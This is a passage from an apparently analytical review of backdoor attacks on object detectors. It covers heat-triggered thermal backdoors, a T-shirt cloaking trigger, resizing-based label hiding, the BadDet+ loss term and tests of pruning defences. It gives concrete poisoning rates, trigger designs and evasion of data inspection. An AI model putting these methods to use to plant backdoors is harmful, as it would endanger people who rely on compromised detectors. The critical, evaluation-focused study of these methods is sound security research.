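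At a 1% poisoning rate, a faint trigger scores 44 points lower on FMB than a more visible one. Only about 12 of the dataset's 1,220 training pairs would be poisoned at that rate, and a network can easily fail to learn a weak signal from so few examples. At 5%, or about 61 pairs, the gap almost disappears. An attacker who wants a faint trigger therefore has to poison more images, which gives an inspector more chances to find an altered label.

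Jiao and colleagues varied the size of the opaque trigger at a poisoning rate of 5% on FMB. Success was 78.30% for a trigger 15 pixels wide, 83.15% at 25, 87.94% at 35 and 86.58% at 45. They conclude that size hardly matters, but this range of almost ten points is larger than any in the heat study's size tests. Dividing the thermal checkerboard more finely did not raise success. An 8-by-8 grid succeeded on 86.58% of pixels and a 35-by-35 grid on 82.24%. Coarse patterns are also easier to produce with heat in a real scene.

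With the opaque trigger, the clean score (mean IoU over all classes) fell from 49.75% to 45.25% at a poisoning rate of 1%, a larger loss than the paper's description of clean accuracy as stable suggests. The score was still about 45% at a rate of 10%, so the loss may have some cause other than the number of false labels. Jiao and colleagues give no matching clean scores for the faint trigger, so its effect on clean accuracy is unknown.

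The result is also limited as evidence about heat, even though half of the trigger is thermal. Jiao and colleagues tested five strengths for each half and concluded that the colour texture plays the dominant role. The faint trigger may therefore work mostly through the colour image, which a purely thermal detector doesn't have.

### Can a real trigger be faint?

Jiao and colleagues claim that their trigger is physically feasible because a simple checkerboard could be made with heating or cooling materials. But they report only digital tests, in which no camera recorded a physical checkerboard.

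In a digital test, a faint trigger lets the car show through. A real object covers what is behind it, so an attacker would have to imitate faintness by making the object look nearly the same as the car. At 20% strength, the checkerboard's black and white squares differ by at most 51 brightness levels out of 256. On a car with a brightness of 100, ordinary blending gives squares of 80 and 131, or about 28.6 °C and 31.9 °C under the heat study's calibration.

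The camera in Yin and colleagues' field tests could easily register a difference of that size, since its rated sensitivity is better than 0.06 °C. Keeping the difference constant outdoors is harder, because wind or sunshine could shift the squares by a degree or two and heat would spread between neighbours. If a hot engine came into view and the camera adjusted its scale to cover three times the temperature range, the 51 levels would shrink to about 17.

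The colour half is harder still, because at 10% strength the texture changes each colour value by at most about 25 levels, and a passing shadow can easily change a car's appearance by more.

Yin and colleagues avoid the problem with a trigger that is strong in the thermal image but unremarkable to the eye. This works against passers-by, who can't see infrared, but not against a data inspector. The heat study's results for low-contrast blocks suggest that reducing the trigger's contrast would damage the detector. A faint texture may avoid this damage because the network can recognise its pattern.

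## What happened when heat triggers were tested in real scenes?

In field tests, a real heated sign worked about as well as grey blocks had in stored images. Yin and colleagues report an average success rate of more than 96% across these tests. But they used one camera in hot weather, and they may have trained the detector on footage of the same places where they tested it. The tests are good evidence that a thermal detector can respond to a real object's heat, but much weaker evidence that the backdoor would work in a new place.

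### One camera and one kind of sign

The camera was a commercial HTI-301 with a 384 × 288 pixel sensor, which has about a third as many pixels as the FLIR street images. The detector was YOLOv5. The trigger was an electric heater hidden behind a signboard, which Yin and colleagues say costs less than $5 to make.

To test the object-affecting attack, they drove the camera along the same route through a car park with and without trigger signs next to randomly chosen cars. To test the range-affecting attack, they fixed the camera at the roadside and kept a sign at one location and viewing angle.

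| | Object-affecting attack | Range-affecting attack |
|---|---|---|
| Scene | Car park | Car park and traffic intersection |
| Camera | On a moving vehicle | Fixed at the roadside |
| Air temperature | 32 °C | 30 °C |
| Frames without the trigger | 788 | 800 |
| Frames with the trigger | 472 | 488 |

The tests covered misclassification and disappearance, with the sign at average temperatures of 26.6 °C and 36.8 °C. In the object-affecting attack, the sign should change the detection result for the car beside it at the intended temperature and have no effect at the other. In the range-affecting attack, temperature set the radius of the affected area, so results should change only for cars inside that circle.

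The highest success rate in the field was 98.38%, about equal to the best digital results, and the average shows that it wasn't an outlier. In the matching test outside the intended temperature or radius, the rate was 8.69%.

The low figure is important because some cars would get a wrong result even if the backdoor did nothing. Suppose such ordinary mistakes account for all of the 8.69%, and are equally common where the backdoor is active. The trigger would then have changed

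(98.38 − 8.69) / (100 − 8.69) = 98.2%

of the cars that the detector would otherwise have got right. Ordinary mistakes at that rate can't explain the result.

Successes are harder to count in the field than in a digital test. In a digital test, every image with a trigger has an otherwise identical copy without one, so the experimenter knows whether the detector finds each car when the trigger is absent. The field frames with and without the trigger come from separate recordings and differ in number, so they can't be paired one to one. If the detector misses a car beside a sign, it might have missed that car anyway. Yin and colleagues do not appear to explain how they matched cars between recordings. The gap between 98.38% and 8.69% is too wide for this problem to overturn the result, but differences of a few percentage points are hard to interpret.

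### Did the detector train on the test scenes?

How to interpret the field tests depends on the training data. If Yin and colleagues trained the detector only on public street images with grey blocks drawn into them, the backdoor carried over from a drawn trigger to a real one, on a new camera and in a new place. If they trained it on some of their own field frames, the backdoor only had to work in the scene where they planted it.

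Their slides describe the recordings, but not how they divided the frames between training and testing. Two results suggest that field frames were in the training data.

The clearer of the two is that the backdoored detector beat the clean one by as much as 9.2 points on images without triggers. Poisoning doesn't obviously explain such an improvement. In the digital tests, most attacks lowered clean accuracy, and one disappearance attack raised it by 0.6 points. But a detector trained on street images from another camera would probably improve a lot if it also trained on a few hundred frames from the car park, because it would learn how cars look through the car park camera. A clean detector without that extra training would be an unfair baseline.

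An unfair baseline could also hide damage from the backdoor. If familiarity with the scene added 12 points and the poisoning removed 3, the backdoored detector would still score 9 points higher than the clean one, and the backdoor would appear harmless to accuracy. A fair comparison would use a detector trained on the same frames with correct labels. If the clean detector did receive that training, the 9.2-point difference is most likely due to chance, which would suggest that the test set was too small to measure clean accuracy well.

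The high success rate also hints that the detector was trained on the real sign. Visible-light detectors trained on synthetic triggers have responded poorly to physical ones, so it would be unusual for a detector trained on a drawn heat block to respond almost as well to a real sign.

Testing in the same scene as the training data is still realistic for some victims. The operator of a fixed surveillance camera might well train the detector on footage from that camera, and an attacker who supplied some of the footage could include the real sign. But a self-driving car has to recognise other vehicles in places that its training data never covered, so the same test is weak evidence of how the backdoor would behave there.

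### How many independent cars?

Neighbouring frames of a video are nearly identical. A vehicle driving at 10 km/h and recording 25 frames a second moves about 11 cm between frames, so a parked car 10 metres ahead and 100 pixels wide grows by about one pixel. If the experimenter randomly splits such frames between training and testing, almost every test frame has a near-copy in the training set, and the detector can score well by memorising particular cars.

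Separating training and test frames properly would remove the near-copies, but the test frames would still not be independent of one another. A standard formula from survey statistics estimates how many independent observations a set of repeated ones is worth:

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

where n is the number of observations, m is the number of frames that show each car, and ρ is the correlation between results for the same car in different frames. In an invented example, 20 cars each appear in 24 frames, which makes 480 observations. With a correlation of 0.5, they are worth about 38 independent ones. The standard error of a 98% success rate rises from 0.6 to 2.3 percentage points.

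The real number could be better or worse. Yin and colleagues may have chosen frames far apart in time, and traffic at the intersection would have brought new cars into view. In the car park, a fixed camera could have filmed the same few parked cars in every frame. Readers could judge the strength of the evidence better from the number of different cars, or from a success rate for each car, than from the number of frames.

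### Was the sign the cue?

Like the digital switching tests, the off-temperature tests rule out the simple explanation that any signboard beside a car confuses the detector.

They are less effective against a subtler one. A sign takes time to heat up, so the recordings at 26.6 °C and 36.8 °C must come from different times. Between them, the sun may have moved, the road may have warmed and the camera may have rescaled its grey levels. A detector trained on frames from both recordings could tell them apart by the shade of the background, without using the sign. The fixed camera makes this easier because it keeps the background in the same place in every frame.

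A simple check would be to paint over the sign in the stored frames and run the detector again. If it still mislabelled the cars, something else in the scene would have to be causing the error.

In the drive through the car park, the same frames show cars with a sign beside them and cars without one. If the cars without signs kept their correct labels, that would be strong evidence that the detector linked each sign to the car beside it, which the digital tests could not establish. Yin and colleagues do not appear to give a separate success rate for the cars without signs.

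The range-affecting test, like the digital version, can't show whether the detector used a car's distance from the sign or the car's position in the picture, because neither the sign nor the camera moved. Comparing the two temperatures doesn't settle this, because a detector could learn one region of the picture for a cool sign and another for a hot sign.

### A cool sign in hot air

With the heater off, the sign averaged 26.6 °C, which is puzzling because the air was at 32 °C in one test and 30 °C in the other. An object left in the shade should drift towards air temperature, and one in the sun should get hotter. Yin and colleagues do not appear to explain the difference.

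Reflected sky could explain part of the difference. If the sign really was at 32 °C, had an emissivity of 0.87 and reflected only a clear sky that radiates like a surface at −20 °C, it would appear to be at 26.6 °C. But an upright sign also reflects the ground and nearby cars. If those were at 32 °C and filled half the reflection, the sign would need an emissivity of about 0.74 to appear at the same temperature, which is low for ordinary paint or plastic.

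The sign might instead have come from an air-conditioned room, although a thin board would warm up within minutes. The camera's absolute readings could also be off by a few degrees, even though it can detect very small differences. Or the 32 °C might come from a weather report rather than a thermometer beside the sign.

The reason the sign looked cool affects whether anyone could reproduce the switch. A sign that looks cool because it reflects the sky would look warmer under a roof or cloud. A sign that looked cool because it had just been brought outside would stop working as it warmed. Reading a contact thermometer on the sign at the same time as the camera would distinguish most of these explanations.

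### Weather, cameras and distance

The two tests took place at similarly high air temperatures, and Yin and colleagues did not compare seasons or measure the effects of sun, wind and rain. To reach the hot setting, the heater has to raise the sign's temperature by about 5 °C in air at 32 °C, but by about 37 °C in freezing air. The larger rise takes nearly eight times as much power if heat loss is proportional to the temperature difference between the sign and the air. Wind would increase the loss further.

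Strong sun could easily warm an unheated sign by 5 °C, which would bring it to the hot setting with the heater off. Rain would cool both the sign and the cars and reduce the contrast between them. On a cold night, a camera that rescales each frame might show the sign as white at both settings.

The two temperatures also fall near opposite ends of the grey scale under the digital calibration. An object at the air temperature of 32 °C would fall in the middle, at about 134. The field tests therefore left out the middle of the scale, where the digital switch was least reliable and where an unheated sign would normally be at that air temperature.

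All the results come from one camera model, so they can't show whether a backdoor would survive a change of sensor or of the software that converts its readings to grey levels. Distance varied as the vehicle drove through the car park, but there appears to be no breakdown of success by distance. That breakdown would matter because the camera's resolution is low. With the same field of view, a sign that spans 6 by 5 pixels at 40 metres in a FLIR-sized image would span only about 4 by 3 pixels in this camera's images.

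The viewing angle changed during the drive but stayed fixed in the roadside test. *Thermal Topology Collapse* concludes that existing infrared patches do not fully withstand bending and stretching. A rigid signboard does not bend or stretch, but from the side it still looks narrower and reflects a different part of its surroundings.

### Has anyone repeated the tests?

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication of the field tests or another backdoor that uses heat against a thermal detector. The conference proceedings entry for Yin and colleagues links to the paper, a supplement and a preprint, but not to code or recordings.

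Other researchers have cited the work without repeating it. Abbasi and colleagues list it in their survey as an attack based on "temperature modulation". Jiao and colleagues cite it as an example of a physical attack, but tested their own colour-and-thermal backdoor only digitally.

The later detector backdoors most similar to the heat-trigger work use visible triggers. Liu and colleagues used a mug, Dunnett and colleagues used a coloured square, and *CIS-BA* (2025) presents a backdoor for real-world scenes that also relies on visible light. These studies don't show whether temperature can trigger a backdoor in a detector.

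Most later research on thermal cameras is about fooling detectors that nobody has tampered with. *Can Autonomous Vehicles Keep Their Cool?* (2026), a survey of thirteen works, covers attacks on infrared cameras and ways to extract information from a vehicle's computer through its heat or power use. It classes the earlier light-bulb and hot-and-cold patches as detector evasion. *Unleashing the Representational Power of Fourier Shapes for Attacking Infrared Object Detection* (2026) criticises earlier infrared attacks for inconsistent evaluation, which makes their results hard to compare, and proposes a standard set of measures.

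A replication should be affordable, since the trigger is cheap and the camera is a commercial product. Labelling new footage would probably take most of the effort. A second team would also need to know which frames the original study used for training and how the camera converted temperature to grey levels. Without those details, a lower success rate could mean that the original result was fragile or that the new team had set up a different experiment.

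## How well do visible triggers, from clothing to weather, work in real scenes?

An ordinary T-shirt can hide its wearer from a backdoored visible-light detector in nearly every frame of a video, if the attacker trained the detector on footage of that shirt. Triggers drawn into the training images transfer less well to real scenes. On real traffic signs, one of the strongest disappearance attacks scored 13 to 34 percentage points below its digital results. Many misclassification attacks add a wrong label to an object without removing the right one, and the success rates in the heat study can't rule this out.

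### A shirt that hides its wearer

In *Comprehensive Evaluation of Cloaking Backdoor Attacks on Object Detector in Real-World*, Ma, Abuadbba and colleagues (2025) used a blue T-shirt with a cartoon bear on it as the trigger. It cost about $3.50 from a Chinese online shop. They filmed three volunteers in this shirt and in black and yellow versions with the same bear, and labelled everybody in each frame except the person in blue. These 552 frames made up just under 4% of the training data, and the rest came from a standard set of everyday photographs.

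They then used a phone to record 19 test videos of different people wearing the shirt, about 11,800 frames in all. An attack succeeds in a frame if no box overlaps the wearer with an IoU of at least 0.5. The table gives average success rates for three one-stage detectors in six kinds of scene.

| Scene | Distance | Light | YOLOv3 | YOLOv4 | CenterNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small room, wearer turning or standing up | 1–2 m | Normal indoor | 90.50% | 94.74% | 100% |
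| Corridor, wearer walking | Up to 5 m | Indoor, partly backlit | 98.11% | 100% | 91.37% |
| Camera moving round a still wearer | Up to 1 m | Normal indoor | 100% | 99.76% | 100% |
| Open ground, wearer walking | Up to 7 m | Sunshine | 99.29% | 99.39% | 98.37% |
| Car park entrance, wearer walking up a ramp | Up to 8 m | Dark to bright | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Basketball court with more than ten people | 1–10 m | Bright sunshine | 100% | 99.11% | 100% |

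In two further videos, shot in a crowded and poorly lit indoor space, the attack success rate was 100% for all three detectors. The backdoor barely changed clean accuracy. For example, YOLOv3 had an mAP of 86.14% with the backdoor and 86.19% without it.

The group first published the T-shirt attack in 2022. The later paper adds Faster R-CNN but repeats the main 2022 figures for these three detectors, so the two papers are one body of evidence. Qian and colleagues also filmed a T-shirt trigger, but Ma and colleagues point out that those videos mostly show one person alone.

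### Distance, angle, movement and light

Ma and colleagues conclude that distance and lighting matter most. The table gives little support for this, because the lowest rates for both YOLO versions come from the small room, where the wearer was never more than 2 metres away. The wearer turns in two of the three videos shot there, so viewing angle is a more likely cause.

Another test by Ma and colleagues provides better evidence on distance. They retrained the backdoored CenterNet on clean photographs so that it could also recognise elephants and stop signs. The attack's success rate stayed at 100% in the four videos shot within 2 metres. In the twelve with longer distances, it fell to an average of 71%, and to 53% in the worst. The weakened backdoor still responded to a shirt that filled much of the frame but often missed one that appeared smaller. The four close videos were all shot indoors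 and most of the others outdoors, so distance may not explain the whole difference.

The first version of the attack used 502 poisoned frames and averaged 85.88% on YOLOv3. Adding 50 frames shot in poor light or from far away raised the average to 97.88% and the score on one of the basketball videos from 58.17% to 100%. This suggests that a physical trigger becomes reliable in difficult conditions once the training data include those conditions. If the researchers chose the 50 frames after seeing which test videos went badly, the later scores somewhat overstate the attack's reliability.

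Angle mattered mainly because it determined whether the bear was visible. When the wearer walked away from the camera, YOLO and CenterNet normally detected the person, with only 5 failures reported in 661 frames. A student who wore the shirt backwards, with the bear facing the camera, went undetected as usual. The circling camera starts behind the wearer, yet the reported attack success is still 100% for two detectors. Ma and colleagues presumably left out the frames in which the bear was hidden, so the rates describe performance while the trigger is visible.

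The attack still worked as people walked, turned, sat down and stood up, and their shirts creased. However, no test isolates movement from the other conditions.

Neighbouring video frames are nearly identical, as in the heat study's field tests, so these rates are less precise than they would be with the same number of independent frames. Before the group added the 50 extra frames, two videos listed with the same entrance, light, distance and number of people scored 99.7% and 70.37%, so they must have differed in something the table doesn't record.

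### Other people's blue shirts

If anybody can buy the trigger, someone may activate the backdoor by accident. Ma and colleagues tested three other blue T-shirts with different pictures, and the detector missed their wearers in 0.42%, 14.5% and 0% of frames.

The middle figure is high enough to matter, and the paper's explanation for it is convincing. The black and yellow shirts in training were counterexample triggers, since their wearers kept correct labels. The detector learned from them that colour mattered, and it ignored red and grey shirts that it had never seen. No training image showed a blue shirt with a different picture, so training did less to teach the detector that the picture mattered.

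Yin and colleagues had the same problem with temperature. Their detectors reacted to blocks of the wrong brightness until the team added such blocks, correctly labeled, to the training data. In both studies, the detector learned a broader trigger than the attacker intended, and each kind of counterexample narrowed the trigger only in the property it varied.

### Why the shirt failed on Faster R-CNN

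With the same poisoned images, Faster R-CNN missed the wearer in only 14.26% of cases on average. Most of that average comes from two videos at the car park entrance, where the miss rates were 89.16% and 80.75%. The other fourteen videos average about 4%, including a third from the same entrance at 5.21%.

Ma and colleagues trace the failure to the detector's first stage, which learns to separate objects from background using a random sample of 256 candidate regions per image. An unlabeled person counts as background, but an image contains so much other background that the sample often leaves that person out. The detector therefore gets few examples in which a person in the blue shirt counts as background.

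Average attack success rose to 94% with an attacker who controlled training, forced those regions into the sample as background, and added a loss term that pushed the wearer's features towards those of a plain block. The mAP on clean images was 79.78%, compared with 79.81% for the clean detector. Faster R-CNN can therefore learn this backdoor, but an attacker who can only supply data may not be able to plant it.

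Yin and colleagues tested Faster R-CNN only for misclassification, and the T-shirt result is another reason to doubt that a heat trigger would hide a car from that detector.

### Poisoned images with correct labels

A careful inspector could find the T-shirt images, because each shows a person without a box. *TransCAB* (2023), from several of the same researchers, removes that clue by exploiting the way training software shrinks images. Photographs are usually larger than a detector's input, and some common shrinking methods use only some of the original pixels. For example, reducing an image to a quarter of its width and height by simple linear interpolation uses about 4 of every 16 pixels. These pixels can form a different picture from the one a person sees at full size.

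In this attack, an inspector looking at the full-size image sees a correct label on every object. Shrinking the image reveals a person in the blue shirt who has no label. For misclassification, the full-size image shows a correctly labeled dining table, and the shrunken image shows the person in the blue shirt in its place, under the table's label.

*TransCAB* reports success rates above 90% in real scenes with 0.14% of the data poisoned, which would be about 20 images in a training set of 14,000. The attacker has to know the detector's input size and the method used to shrink images, which is often easy because most users keep the defaults.

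However, Ma and colleagues acknowledge in their later paper that resizing an image twice at random defeats the method. They also write that, at a low poisoning rate, the method works only against one-stage detectors, but *TransCAB* reports success on Faster R-CNN, which is a two-stage detector. The two statements may refer to different attack goals, since the demonstration video for Faster R-CNN shows misclassification rather than disappearance.

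The trick would probably be less useful against thermal data. FLIR's street images are already 640 pixels wide, the usual input width for YOLOv5, so the software would hardly need to shrink them.

### Balls, umbrellas and glowing ink

*Detector Collapse* (2024) used natural objects, such as a basketball, as triggers. One version of the attack floods the output with false detections, and the other makes the detector miss objects. Fixed drawn patterns had often failed to activate the backdoor in real scenes, so the researchers varied the trigger's appearance during training. They report gains of roughly 10 to 60 percentage points over earlier attacks across several detectors and benchmarks, but these gains don't show how often a real ball would activate the backdoor.

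A trigger can also be a relation between objects. Ma and colleagues describe an early digital example in which a detector mistook a person holding an umbrella for a traffic light. *CIS-BA* (2025) and *Phantom* (2026) also build triggers from relations between objects. *Phantom* interferes with non-maximum suppression, the step in which a detector discards boxes that overlap a more confident one, and reports wrong labels, misplaced boxes, and objects that appear or disappear. Relational triggers would be hard to recognise because each object looks harmless on its own.

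*FIGhost* (2025) painted fluorescent ink on traffic signs and tested it on YOLOv11, Faster R-CNN and two models that answer questions about images. Fluorescent ink can be hard to see until ultraviolet light makes it glow, so an attacker with an ultraviolet lamp could choose when the trigger appears. Among visible triggers, this is the closest to the heated sign, which also changes without moving. Sunlight also contains ultraviolet, so the ink would have to stay dim enough in daylight for the attacker to keep that control.

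These triggers differ greatly in how likely they are to appear by chance. In the last column of the table, only the T-shirt entry is based on a test, and the rest are judgements.

| Trigger | Who decides when it appears | Activation by accident |
|---|---|---|
| Shop-bought T-shirt | Whoever wears it | Anyone with the same shirt, and sometimes a similar one |
| Basketball | Whoever brings it | Likely near courts and playgrounds |
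| Person with an umbrella | Whoever carries it | Likely whenever it rains |
| Small coloured square on a sign | Whoever sticks it on | Unlikely, though people do put stickers on signs |
| Fluorescent ink | Whoever paints and lights it | Unlikely |
| Heated signboard | Whoever runs the heater | Possible if the sun warms it |
| Rain, fog or shadow | Nobody | Certain in every affected scene |

An attacker may sometimes benefit when people activate a trigger by accident. Ma and colleagues suggest that someone could choose a company's uniform as the trigger, so that a self-driving car fails to detect the company's employees. The employees would be wearing the trigger without knowing it.

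Weather would be an awkward trigger because it is so common. If it rains in 10% of a buyer's test images and the backdoor hides 90% of the people in those images, the detector would miss 9% of all people in an ordinary accuracy test. The buyer would probably notice. The backdoor would stay hidden only if nearly all the test images showed dry weather. A rare object, by contrast, may never appear in the test set.

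### From drawn triggers to real signs

The T-shirt group trained on footage of the real shirt. Most attackers in the literature instead draw the trigger into stored images, which takes less effort. Doan, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) found in *On the Credibility of Backdoor Attacks Against Object Detectors in the Physical World* that poisoning a detector with drawn triggers does not produce an effective attack in real scenes, although the same approach works for image classifiers.

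Their remedy, MORPH, puts pictures of real triggers into the training data. It divides each training image into a grid and pastes extra objects carrying the trigger into empty cells. In their videos, the detector classifies give-way and 80 km/h signs with the trigger as 110 km/h signs, and cars as motorcycles. In other tests, it fails to detect stop signs and several other types.

Dunnett and colleagues object that MORPH needs a separate collection of objects to paste and scenes with enough empty space. They compared MORPH with other attacks, using a blue square as the trigger and testing on the real signs that Doan and colleagues had released. All the detectors had trained on a different collection of street photographs.

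The results partly support Doan and colleagues. Training with pictures of real triggers does seem to prepare a detector for them, since MORPH lost little or nothing between digital and physical tests. When the goal was to make YOLOv5 misclassify signs, MORPH succeeded on 66.37% of signs with digitally drawn triggers and 73.71% of signs with real ones. Its success rate also rose on the other three detectors.

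But MORPH also started from a low level. The older attack of Chan and colleagues, trained only on drawn triggers, fell from 96.57% to 82.08% on YOLOv5 and still ended up ahead. It had the higher success rate on real signs for all four detectors. That is hard to square with a general claim that drawn triggers fail in the real world. (Dunnett and colleagues adapted MORPH's disappearance attack to their own test and were promoting a competing method, so their scores may not show it at its best.)

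### Penalising the correct answer

The competing method is BadDet+, which adds a term to the training loss. Ordinary poisoning rewards the detector for giving the wrong answer about an object with a trigger. BadDet+ also penalises it directly for giving the right one:

penalty = sum of −log(1 − σ(z − τ))

Here z is the network's raw score for the object's true class, τ is a threshold, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The sum covers every predicted box that overlaps sufficiently with an object carrying the trigger. A score 3 units above the threshold adds about 3.05 to the sum, and a score 3 units below it adds about 0.05. Training therefore penalizes confident correct answers much more than weak ones. The penalty does not apply to objects without the trigger.

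The full loss is the ordinary loss plus the penalty multiplied by a constant, λ. The same penalty serves both goals because, once it suppresses the true class, the ordinary loss trains the detector to predict the attacker's chosen class, or "no object" if the attacker has deleted the label.

Dunnett and colleagues compared BadDet+ with MORPH and with plain label deletion, in which the attacker draws a trigger on an object and removes the object's label. The table shows how often each attack hid a traffic sign when the trigger had a fixed position in training and testing. FCOS is another one-stage detector, and DINO is a transformer-based detector.

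| Detector | BadDet+, digital | BadDet+, real | Label deletion, digital | Label deletion, real | MORPH, digital | MORPH, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 93.77% | 59.59% | 59.02% | 14.54% | 13.21% | 15.22% |
| Faster R-CNN | 94.90% | 61.95% | 4.21% | 0.53% | 12.89% | 7.72% |
| DINO | 97.75% | 85.16% | 94.40% | 70.28% | 64.29% | 54.87% |
| YOLOv5 | 92.95% | 65.56% | 65.05% | 35.50% | 54.37% | 50.65% |

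BadDet+ was clearly the strongest attack, but it lost about a third of its success on three of the four detectors when the blue squares were real. Label deletion lost a larger share of its success, which supports the warning from Doan and colleagues. It also failed almost completely on Faster R-CNN, consistent with the T-shirt results.

These rates count every sign that the detector fails to report correctly, including signs it would have missed without the backdoor. Such misses must be very rare for Faster R-CNN, because the failed label-deletion attack left only 0.53% of real signs unreported. Nearly all of the 61.95% is therefore due to the backdoor. For YOLOv5, the lowest rate of any attack on real signs was about 20%, and ordinary misses could account for some of that.

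The drop in attack success from digital to real tests also combines the effects of two changes. The squares were physical instead of drawn digitally, and the signs, locations and cameras were different. Drawing the square digitally onto clean footage of the same real signs would separate the two effects. If success stayed high, the drop would be due to the physical square, and if it fell, to the new scenes.

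These figures strengthen the earlier suspicion that Yin and colleagues trained on some of their field recordings. Their best field result, 98.38%, is much closer to the T-shirt results, where the detector had trained on film of the real trigger, than to the results for drawn squares.

### Placement, size and colour

Dunnett and colleagues trained a second set of detectors with the square at random positions on the sign. In digital tests of disappearance, BadDet+ did about 5 to 10 points worse with random placement. On real signs, three of the detectors changed by 1 to 3 points in the attacker's favour, while DINO fell from 85.16% to 76.75%. Therefore, an attacker who can't place a sticker exactly seems to lose little by training on varied positions. However, the real squares were only placed high on the sign, low on it, or both, so the test covers few of the positions used in training.

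Plain label deletion was much less tolerant. With YOLOv5 its digital success fell from 65.05% with fixed placement to 17.32% with random placement. (*DETOUR*, described earlier, found a far larger loss when a trigger moved to places that the training data had not covered.)

One experiment tested trigger size using Align, an attack that places triggers in the background of training images without changing any labels. The original attack uses a trigger of fixed pixel size. On Faster R-CNN, it hid 61.81% of objects when the trigger was that size, but only 38.23% when the trigger scaled with the object. After training with random trigger sizes, the rates were 61.63% and 61.93%, respectively. FCOS and DINO showed the same pattern. Earlier experiments on trigger size in visible-light detectors were consistent with these results.

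On FCOS, the blue square hid 83.68% of signs and the green and yellow ones 96.27%, so colour mattered more than Dunnett and colleagues suggest when they describe its effect as minimal. Red and yellow both worked better than blue, although the researchers had expected them to be harder because many traffic signs contain those colours. The colour comparison was entirely digital, since the real signs carried only blue squares. A different colour might have reduced the losses on real signs as well.

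BadDet+ requires control of training, and its strong results came from poisoning 50% of the images, far above the heat study's default of 20%. The attack also lowered clean accuracy on signs by one to six points. On a set of everyday photographs, the disappearance version lowered DINO's mAP from 50.4% to 44.43%, which a careful buyer might notice.

### Two labels on one sign

A detector can report the same object under two classes because non-maximum suppression usually works on one class at a time. A "stop sign" box can therefore suppress another "stop sign" box on the same object, but not a "speed limit" box.

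The success rate does not account for such double reports, so Dunnett and colleagues also give the true detection rate. In their digital tests, described earlier, Faster R-CNN produced many double reports.

On real signs, Chan and colleagues' attack on Faster R-CNN had a success rate of 94.06%, one of the highest in the study. But the true detection rate was 99.01%, so the detector lost the correct label on fewer than 1% of the signs. Together, the two rates imply that at least 93% of the signs received both the correct label and the attacker's label.

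In general, if S is the success rate and T the true detection rate, the share of objects whose label the attack really replaced lies between

S − T (or 0, if that is negative) and the smaller of S and 100 − T

The table applies this to misclassification on real signs with fixed triggers. The "replaced" columns are calculated from the published rates.

| Detector | Poisoned data only: success | True detection | Replaced | BadDet+: success | True detection | Replaced |
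|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 79.79% | 81.24% | 0–19% | 85.16% | 44.41% | 41–56% |
| Faster R-CNN | 94.06% | 99.01% | 0–1% | 89.80% | 26.79% | 63–73% |
| DINO | 79.83% | 22.18% | 58–78% | 81.54% | 18.53% | 63–81% |
| YOLOv5 | 82.08% | 21.77% | 60–78% | 67.66% | 30.90% | 37–68% |

On Faster R-CNN, BadDet+ succeeds less often than poisoned data alone but is far better at replacing labels. On YOLOv5, poisoned data alone does better on both measures, and Dunnett and colleagues conclude that λ = 0, meaning no penalty, suits that detector best. Their broader statement that poisoned data alone can't plant a strong backdoor is therefore too broad for misclassification on YOLOv5, the detector used in most of the heat experiments.

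They offer two reasons for the difference between detectors. Faster R-CNN and FCOS train several overlapping predictions for each object, so some can keep the old label while others learn the new one. They say DINO and YOLO train only one, which doesn't quite fit YOLOv5 because it can assign an object to more than one grid cell. The second reason, which seems more useful for YOLOv5, is that its loss scores every class separately and penalises even a modest leftover score for the true class. Changing the label therefore already has much of the same effect as the BadDet+ penalty.

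### What this means for the heat study

Yin and colleagues do not give a true detection rate, so their misclassification figures are upper limits on how often the label was replaced.

The gap between those limits and the actual replacement rates depends on the detector. True detection rates from the digital sign tests allow a rough estimate. For YOLOv5, the true detection rate was 3.14%, so the heat trigger's 97.46% success rate would become a replacement rate of 94% to 97%, a trivial correction. For Faster R-CNN, the true detection rate was 85.74%, so a 90.01% success rate would shrink to a replacement rate of 4% to 14%. The heat study's claim to have fooled both kinds of detector might then hold only for YOLOv5.

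These are illustrations, since one study used a warm block on a car and the other a blue square on a sign. The counting methods also differ, because the heat study excludes cars that the detector misses without the trigger. I still expect the thermal Faster R-CNN figures to include many double reports, because these come from how the detector trains and have little to do with what the camera records.

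The field tests reassuringly used YOLOv5, but its true detection rate rose from 3.14% on drawn triggers to 21.77% on real ones. If a real heated sign behaved the same way, a misclassification success rate of 98% would mean replaced labels on about 76% to 78% of cars.

Whether a second label does harm depends on the system that uses the detector's output. A car that brakes for both people and vehicles would still brake, while a gate that opens for authorised vehicles might open even if a second box gives the object a different label. Some systems keep only the most confident label for each object, so the outcome depends on which label scores higher, which neither rate records. Both rates also depend on the confidence cut-off, because a low one keeps weak second labels that a stricter system would discard.

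The problem doesn't affect the heat study's disappearance results, because a car that kept its correct label would count as a failure there. For the misclassification results, anyone who still has the backdoored detectors and the test images could easily find the missing rate by running the detectors on the images again and counting the cars detected as both "person" and "car".

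## Can these backdoors be detected or removed?

No defence has yet removed a heat backdoor while keeping the detector usable. Yin and colleagues tested three defences. Pruning and fine-pruning, which try to remove a backdoor, either left it working or made the detector unusable. Neural Cleanse, which tries to detect a backdoor, failed to find it. But the tests have flaws that may make heat backdoors look harder to defend against than they are.

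Yin and colleagues tested pruning and fine-pruning on one temperature-switched backdoor, and Neural Cleanse on one object-affecting and one range-affecting backdoor. All of these tests used stored thermal images. Other researchers have designed defences specifically for object detectors, but nobody appears to have tried them on thermal images, temperature-switched triggers or Yin and colleagues' range-affecting triggers. Any estimate of how well they would work against heat triggers is therefore an inference from how they work.

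### Cutting out neurons

Pruning removes neurons that are mostly inactive on clean images, because a backdoor may occupy them. This should disable the backdoor and barely affect normal detection. Fine-pruning then trains the detector further on clean data to repair any damage.

Yin and colleagues chose a YOLOv5 detector with a disappearance trigger that worked only at a brightness of 192 to 255. They pruned layers near the end of the network, then trained each pruned detector on clean data for 20 rounds. The table gives average precision for people and cars, with the unpruned detector in the first row.

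| Layers pruned | Neurons removed | Pruning: people | Cars | Attack success | Fine-pruning: people | Cars | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 78.3% | 81.7% | 95.41% | – | – | – |
| 21–24 | 50% | 77.3% | 80.9% | 95.41% | 19.3% | 25.2% | 9.24% |
| 21–24 | 80% | 77.4% | 80.7% | 95.49% | 23.0% | 33.1% | 22.11% |
| 21–24 | 95% | 77.4% | 79.9% | 95.49% | 23.2% | 30.1% | 12.37% |
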